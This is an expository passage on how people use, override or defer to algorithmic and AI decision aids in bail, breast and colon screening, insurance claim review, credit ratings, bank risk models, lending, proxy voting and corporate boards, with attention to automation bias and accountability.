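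In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether overrides improve bail decisions. This is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would detain. The researchers used the behavior of those defendants to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with following the program.

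About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the program. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the program lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

A court could not tell these two groups of judges apart by counting overrides if both disagreed with the program equally often. Banning overrides would improve the average decision by this measure, but it would also stop the judges who know when the program is wrong from correcting it. The court could instead give each judge regular reports on the results of past overrides, although Angelova and colleagues did not test whether this would help.

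Their measure covers misconduct before trial but not the defendant's claim to an explanation. The scores in Wisconsin and Virginia are simple sums of points, so a lawyer can check the arithmetic and correct a wrongly recorded conviction, but can't dispute the client's age. If a judge overrides the score and detains the client, the lawyer can ask for the judge's reasons and usually seek review by another court. That court may accept the reasons even if the judge's overrides, taken together, are no better than chance.

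## Records of deployed systems in medicine

Judges usually decide alone, but doctors' routine work often includes a second opinion. Two radiologists may read the same X-ray, or a group of specialists may agree on a cancer treatment. Software can change these collective decisions by advising the doctors, replacing one of them, or selecting which cases get a second opinion.

### Two readers and a discussion

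European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, a breast X-ray offered to women of a certain age whether or not they have symptoms. The radiologists recall the woman for tests if they see something suspicious, and they can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at it again and decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

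Mammography screening programmes differ in whether the two radiologists form their opinions independently. The German programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first's assessment, so the first's mistake can influence the second.

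Software can serve as a third reader in this arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. Software can also replace the second reader, or sort mammograms by risk so that only the riskiest get two readers. A large randomised trial in Sweden tested this sorting, which is called triage.

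### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists were told to look at the images without the marks first.

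Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted it to make radiologists slower to recall low-risk women and more alert when the risk was high. The researchers were trying to make good use of the same tendency that experimenters call automation bias when it causes errors.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. The last row of the table comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round.

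| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers from 44 percent fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so AI-supported screening met their criterion. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists a reduction in interval cancers among its key findings but also quotes the researchers' warning that the trial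 was too small to show superiority.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). The other 65 or so may include tumours that the next screening would have found, when treatment is harder, and tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Finding a harmless tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to needless surgery.

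Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, but both figures include any harmless tumours among the cancers caught.

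MASAI is still the best evidence that automated advice can improve a medical decision on a large scale. Most of its weaknesses concern whether the result would hold elsewhere. The radiologists all worked at one unit, most were experienced, and they used one program with one make of X-ray machine. The control group also received Skåne's version of double reading, and two readers who cannot see each other's assessments might do better.

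### What became of disagreement

In the AI group, about 92 percent of mammograms had only one reader, so no second radiologist could disagree. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and send more cases to consensus meetings. The share of women whose cases went to a meeting was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.8 percent with AI and 3.7 percent without it.

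But radiologists with AI asked for a meeting almost twice as often per reading. The totals in the table include two readings for each consensus meeting. Without those, about 57,200 initial readings led to 2,023 meetings in the AI group, or one meeting for every 28 readings. In the group without AI, about 105,800 led to 1,958, or one for every 54. The software may have flagged some of the cases that a second reader would have questioned, or radiologists may have become more cautious when reading alone. Hernström and colleagues count the meetings but do not report what prompted them, so the trial cannot distinguish these explanations.

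Radiologists also often disagreed with the software. It labelled about 1 percent of mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of them. Among the first 80,000 women screened, 136 of the 189 recalled from this group had cancer, so the radiologists seem to have chosen well. A count of how many of the others later developed cancer would be needed to tell whether the radiologists were right not to recall them.

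The Polish job counsellors, by contrast, hardly ever changed the profiles their program proposed. A radiologist can check a flag against the image, and most of those in the trial read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. They also learn from further tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that ignoring an AI's warning carries a legal risk, but the Swedish radiologists still rejected most of their AI's strongest warnings.

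The radiologists' check on the low-risk mammograms is harder to assess. In the first analysis, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would work for about 100 hours, on average, to find one. Few people can stay alert for that long with so little to find. Lång and colleagues keep a human reader partly because the law is unclear about software that reads alone, so the radiologist takes responsibility as well as looking for cancer.

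False alarms did not increase in the trial, so the researchers concluded that there was no harmful automation bias. That rules out only one form of it, in which radiologists recall healthy women because of the software's advice. Radiologists might also overlook a cancer because the software gave it a low score. The later figures on interval cancers suggest that any such harm was smaller than the benefits, at least during the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over time.

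### Colonoscopy and the fear of lost skill

A radiologist can correct the software only if she can still read a mammogram without it. Researchers have studied the possible loss of this kind of ability, known as deskilling, mainly in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this software raised the share of examinations where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

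In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who had become used to AI assistance performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

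A heavier workload may have caused the drop instead. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

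The patients may also have changed. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination. Detection was low even with the software on, at 25.3 percent, although after adjustment the difference from the original rate could be due to chance. Either a change in the patients or a loss of vigilance that the software only partly made up for could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

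Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. This could affect MASAI, where the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. But without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the screening programme had found before the trial, so there is no sign that MASAI's result came from radiologists getting worse.

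A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent at first, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and fell to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's final share differed significantly from its first.

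The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors no longer have the software. That would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit better than the idea of a lost skill. Deskilling could still affect patients whose doctor uses AI on most days but not for their examination. The Norwegian result is less certain for beginners, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

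Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori later wrote that the Polish study raises hypotheses that proper trials need to test. In a letter also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. A hospital that measured only assisted performance could not know whether its doctors were still able to check the software.

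### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting in which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a treatment for a cancer patient. Researchers who test software for these boards usually measure concordance, the share of cases in which the software recommends what the board chose.

The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared it with the tumour board of a hospital in Bengaluru on 638 breast cancers and reported 93 percent concordance. The study counted agreement whenever the board's choice was among the treatments that Watson recommended or listed "for consideration". Because treatments had changed since the board's first decisions, the board reviewed the cases where it had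 disagreed with Watson again, without seeing Watson's answers. This second review could only increase the agreement, because it left out the cases where the board and Watson had already agreed.

Tests of language models have used the same measure. Sorin and colleagues (2023), in *Large language model (ChatGPT) as a support tool for breast tumor board*, tested an early version of ChatGPT, now long out of date, on the records of ten patients. Its advice resembled the board's decision in seven. With so few patients, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

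Concordance, even if perfect, is a poor measure of deliberation. Most patients may have a cancer for which the guidelines recommend one treatment, and a program that looks up the guideline will match the board's recommendation for all of them. The board is most useful for the remaining patients, such as a woman whose heart is too weak for the standard drug, or one who would rather have a shorter life at home than another operation. A program could get every such case wrong and still score 90 percent. A high score could also mean that the program repeats the board's mistakes.

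Concordance also depends on the question asked. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 language models stories about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged his own health, for example by drinking. On a five-point scale of how responsible this patient was for his behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 and people 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually preferred to choose at random. A hospital that had tested only judgments of responsibility would have expected the models to agree with people about who should get the kidney.

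Concordance studies compare the conclusions that doctors and software reach separately. They do not show how seeing the software's advice before a discussion affects a board of doctors. The advice might include a drug the board had overlooked, or a junior doctor might keep quiet because the advice matches the senior surgeon's view. A trial like the one Grimon and Mills ran with child-protection teams could test this by giving boards the advice for randomly chosen patients, then comparing discussions and patients' health with and without it.

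### The insurer's signature

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to make that decision, so that a qualified person is responsible for it. The doctor's signature is meant to show that somebody has judged the case.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a fixed-rule program at the insurer Cigna that compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not cover. According to company records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches and rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they had not opened the patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for speeding up payments and that nobody was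 denied care, since patients had already had the treatment. Patients could still be billed for treatment that Cigna refused to cover.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but let others continue. One surviving argument was that the insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

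UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a statistical program called nH Predict to estimate how long an elderly patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Families sued the same month, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the program in place of doctors' judgement to end payments too early. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

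In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He let the families argue that the company had broken its contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

The families' best-known allegation is that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, which they base on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have shown that 0.18 percent of refusals were wrong and 0.02 percent were right, and nobody has tested the other 99.8 percent. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be far below 90 percent. But UnitedHealth cannot use these figures to show that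 the untested refusals were correct.

Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began a pilot in January 2026 called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR). It covers six states, and the government planned it to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that the government considers open to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Under the government's rules, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage, but that clinician works on the companies' behalf. The companies receive a share of the money their reviews save, which gives them a financial reason to refuse necessary care, although it does not prove that they will.

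### Asking for reasons

A woman whose cancer was missed on a mammogram can ask the hospital to review the image. It still exists, so another radiologist can say whether the tumour was visible. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had been highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. The radiologist who first read the mammogram can be wrong or forget the case, but she looked at the image and can explain what she would count as suspicious.

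If the reporting on PxDx is accurate, the doctor who signed a refusal has no such explanation to give. Cigna could still state the rule, for example that it does not pay for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, and the patient's own doctor could argue that the rule or the diagnosis code is wrong. A prediction from nH Predict would be harder to dispute, because the fact that similar patients stayed 17 days does not explain why this patient can manage the stairs at home. To explain that, someone at UnitedHealth would have to examine her condition, and the families and the company disagree about whether anyone did.

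The two settings also differ in who has to act before anyone notices a mistake. Swedish researchers could find missed cancers through the regional cancer registry, whether or not the women complained. An insurer's wrongful refusal usually comes to light only if the patient challenges it, and someone recovering from a stroke may have neither the strength to appeal nor the money to stay in the nursing home while she waits.

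## Records of deployed systems in finance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks and pension funds bought mortgage securities without examining the underlying mortgages, much as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals without opening the files. The buyers relied on credit ratings, graded opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay, which rating agencies produced partly with statistical models. There is an unusually full public record of how these institutions used an outside opinion in place of their own assessment.

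### Ratings written into the rules

Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, issued nearly all the ratings that mattered. AAA is the highest grade, and anything below the BBB grades counts as speculative. American regulators had used ratings since 1975 in rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a firm's losses. Under rules adopted in 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans. If it sold the loans and bought mortgage securities instead, it needed only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA-rated securities, but $16 for BB-rated ones.

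Ratings also determined what some investors could own. Regulators restricted money market funds to debt with high ratings, and many pension funds set themselves similar limits.

For these purposes a rating was more than advice. A bank that doubted an AAA rating could hold more capital than the rules required, but it would then earn a lower return than its competitors on the same security. Regulators, who should have questioned the banks' judgement, relied on the same ratings. According to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, Mary Schapiro, who then headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed that AAA securities would remain easy to sell.

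### How correlation entered a rating

A securitisation pools thousands of mortgages and divides the payments into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only when the tranches below it are gone. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with the lower tranches of existing mortgage securities. Bankers could therefore turn a collection of BBB-rated securities into a new product that was mostly rated AAA.

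Whether the new AAA rating made sense depended on default correlation, the tendency of the pooled securities to fail together. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default, which happens about once in 50 million cases if the defaults are independent.

Now suppose that all the bonds depend on house prices. There is a 10 percent chance of a slump, in which each bond has a 32 percent chance of defaulting. Without a slump, that chance is 2 percent. Each bond's overall chance of defaulting is still 5 percent (0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5). But a slump almost always causes more than 20 defaults, so the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten. Someone who studied the bonds one at a time could not tell whether the tranche deserved the highest rating or a very poor one.

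The commission's 2011 report describes how Moody's chose these numbers. For the default risk of each security in a CDO, it used the rating its own staff had already given that security, without looking at the mortgages. It had little historical data on correlation. Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the commission that the firm had asked its analysts how closely related they thought the different types of security were. He said they "made them up". The analysts' guesses went into the model, and investors saw only the resulting rating.

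Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave an AAA rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It later downgraded 83 percent of those from 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the three credit rating agencies were "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, a lack of staff and weak public oversight. Four of the ten commissioners rejected the report's overall account of the crisis, but three of them also listed credit rating failures among the essential causes.

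*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA securities backed directly by private mortgages had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013. This is a poor result for supposedly safe debt, but the loss was much smaller than the downgrades suggest. The worst failures were among CDOs, where the assumption about correlation mattered most.

The commission also said that investors had often relied on ratings blindly. Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, tested this using the yields on mortgage securities when they were first sold. Buyers who had studied the mortgages should have demanded higher yields on the riskier securities within each grade. Yields did predict later defaults within the lower grades, but not among AAA securities. This is consistent with AAA buyers relying on the rating, although some may have thought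 a loss too unlikely to be worth investigating.

Credit ratings are an imperfect guide to software. A committee of analysts voted on each rating and could depart from the model. The companies selling the securities also paid for the ratings, unlike a city that buys a risk score for its own use. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* treats this conflict of interest as a major cause of the ratings' inaccuracy. But the conflict doesn't explain why the same mistake reached so many balance sheets, since an honest agency with a bad estimate of correlation would also have misled everyone who relied on it.

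### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. In the same year the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles against "mechanistic reliance", in which firms and regulators act on a rating automatically without assessing the risk themselves.

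American bank regulators replaced the credit ratings of securitisations with a formula in 2013, and the SEC removed ratings from its rules for money market funds in 2015. It is less clear whether firms now think harder about credit. They may still consult ratings, and investors still write them into private contracts. The Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy during the pandemic in 2020.

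From 2009, American insurance regulators set capital requirements for mortgage securities using loss estimates from the investment firms PIMCO and, later, BlackRock instead of credit ratings. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found the estimates informative. But insurers needed only about a fifth of the capital that the old system would have required, because the new rules covered expected losses and left almost no cushion for unexpected ones.

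The rating agencies' role in regulation changed more than their incentives did. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had done little about issuers paying for their own ratings, and the Bloomberg News column *The Bond Raters Still Need to Be Fixed* argues that the root problems remain. Neither source measures the effect of the reforms, but Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) did so for corporate bonds in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. They found that after the law made agencies easier to sue, the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by warning more often, like the radiologists who fear a lawsuit over a missed tumour.

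### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase used its own models to assess its risks in 2012 and still lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man who held them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces the bank's risk figures from the trading desk to its senior managers.

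The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Managers monitored the office mainly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. According to the request, a better model would soon lower the VaR.

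At the end of the month the office adopted the new model, which cut its VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without any change in positions. By the end of March, the portfolio had roughly tripled in size since the start of the year.

Part of the reduction was a mistake. JPMorgan's internal inquiry found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved the measured change, so a rise from 100 to 110 came out as 4.8 percent rather than 9.5 percent. The bank's model reviewers knew about the manual process and had approved the model on condition that the office automate it.

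JPMorgan staff disputed the computer's output rather than simply deferring to it. According to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013), traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower them. Another measure projected in February that the bank could lose $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*.

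The projection came very close to the real loss, but partly by luck. It described an extreme outcome for the portfolio as it stood in February, and the traders kept adding to the portfolio after that. Staff accepted the model that allowed the trades to continue and rejected the one that did not. The experiments on selective adherence found this pattern in individuals who chose which predictions to believe. An organisation can also replace the model. The old VaR model may have been too cautious, as the office's analysts believed, but they had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion in January.

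The bank's limits did not stop trading automatically. Dimon said a breach should lead to a conversation, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises the Senate findings. The office breached its limits more than 330 times in four months, yet managers discussed the limit and the model but rarely discussed the trades. The bank gave investigators few messages in which anyone asked whether the strategy made sense.

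Accountability came after the loss and fell mostly on the bank. It paid about $920 million to four regulators in 2013, and its board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. American prosecutors charged two former employees but dropped the charges in 2017. Investigators could reconstruct who had approved the new limit and model because the bank had kept the emails. Today's rules on model risk and senior managers' duties are meant to make someone ask such questions before a loss occurs.

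### Lenders who could adjust the score

Evidence from lending is more favourable to human discretion than the London Whale case is, at least where lenders soon learn the results of their decisions. The London Whale case might seem a reason to keep staff away from the model.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied firms that used a credit-scoring company's model to decide how much credit to allow. The researchers worked with the company to add a slider to its platform that let lenders adjust the machine-generated score to reflect their own views. They gave the slider to a randomly chosen half of the lenders and compared the two groups. According to Sutherland's summary in *Technology is changing lending* (2021), lenders with the slider departed from the model's recommended credit line, and after those departures late payments fell more and sales orders grew.

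The model was already only one input to the decision, so lenders without the slider could also disregard it. The experiment therefore tested an easy way of combining a lender's knowledge with a score, not the effect of having discretion at all. The researchers assigned the slider at random, but lenders chose when to use it. They may have picked customers whose finances were about to improve anyway, although a good lender should spot such customers.

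*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than those approved by the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human process did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider at thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, for example if an underwriter earned more by approving a loan than by rejecting it.

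These results are compatible because the car lender compared people with software, while Costello and colleagues gave people a new way to correct the software. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when such correction is worthwhile. It examines small-business loans that officers decided on after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the shop, and less when their own incentives interfered.

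ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This is a better result than Skitka got by telling students to check every instruction in a flight simulator, possibly because loan officers have more information to check the advice against than students watching gauges under time pressure.

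Profit and repayment are also incomplete measures of a good decision. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Soft information, which makes an officer's judgement valuable to the bank, may be the hardest kind for an applicant to contest. She can correct a wrong income figure, but she may never learn that the officer thought her shop looked badly run.

### Votes at company meetings

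Fund managers vote at thousands of company meetings each year on behalf of the people whose money they invest. Most cannot study every proposal, so they buy recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate this business, and critics complain that some investors copy their recommendations.

In early 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using outside proxy advisers for votes at American companies. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, citing a company memo, reports that the arm manages over $4.5 trillion and was the first major investment firm to do so. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) report in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that the advisers' replacement, an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan's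 chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had strongly criticised the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis before the change, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026).

JPMorgan's portfolio managers still decide how to vote, so Proxy IQ replaces another company's advice with automated advice. If each large investor built its own system, their votes might become less alike than when most of them bought advice from the same two firms. The gain would be smaller if the systems ran on the same few language models and made similar mistakes. JPMorgan also can no longer attribute an unpopular vote to an outside adviser.

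Companies may find it harder to dispute a recommendation under the new arrangement. ISS and Glass Lewis publish their voting guidelines, so a company can argue that an adviser misapplied its own policy. American funds must disclose how they voted, but those records do not show what Proxy IQ recommended or how often a manager disagreed. Disclosing that information would be a first step.

### A board member that is a program

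Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has added a neural network called SKAI to its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent member of the board with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025. The prime minister chaired that meeting, and the agenda included the fund's results for the first nine months of the year.

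The *Board of Directors* section of Samruk-Kazyna's own report lists SKAI as a member of the fund's board at the end of 2025. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange, says that the board "consists of eight people". If SKAI is one of the eight, the other seven are human. Its vote could then turn a four-to-three majority among them into a tie, but could never reverse a majority. Its analysis could have far more influence than its vote if the other members read it before they discuss a proposal.

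Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. That depends on whether SKAI has ever changed a decision, which the announcements do not show. The title is a problem either way, because an independent director is supposed to question management and answer for the result. SKAI can produce questions, but like other software it cannot answer for the result. If it voted for a disastrous investment, anyone holding the board to account would have to turn to the other members, who might say that the independent member had agreed with them, or to the staff who chose its documents and instructions.

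The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 suggested that financial firms think of AI as "synthetic" workers. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version, released in October, dropped this idea and warned that AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with little supervision, "do not reason like humans". The final version assigns oversight of AI to the board and senior management.

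### How well firms understand their AI

Most financial firms are more cautious than Samruk-Kazyna. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published a survey in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80 percent of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had given any broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions and carried them out.

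This arrangement works only if the people can assess the recommendations. Outside companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, adds that only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems, while 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Investors before 2008 who accepted ratings without seeing the mortgages were in a similar position, though they could at least compare several agencies' ratings.

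The figures are self-reported by firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and do not represent the whole sector. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that, in the 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it. The respondents and the scope of the questions have since changed, so the two surveys cannot show whether understanding has improved.

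According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA examined firms' practices in 2026 and found that some had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to challenge a decision. The FCA presented these as examples and did not say how common they were.

### Shared suppliers and shared errors

Regulators also worry that many firms depend on the same few companies. In the British survey, three providers accounted for 79 percent of firms' relationships for cloud services and computing power, and three accounted for 54 percent of relationships for access to AI models. The first figure mainly concerns what happens if a provider fails, since two banks that rent computers from the same company can run different credit models. The second is more relevant to correlated error, although two banks can also use the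 same language model for unrelated tasks.

A misjudgement shared by many firms may take longer to notice than an outage, which is obvious within minutes. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misestimate the same risks and misprice credit, and that some households or businesses could lose access to services. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a concern that correlated errors could spread gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms. The February minutes record members' view that firms could suffer correlated operational failures even if their underlying models differed.

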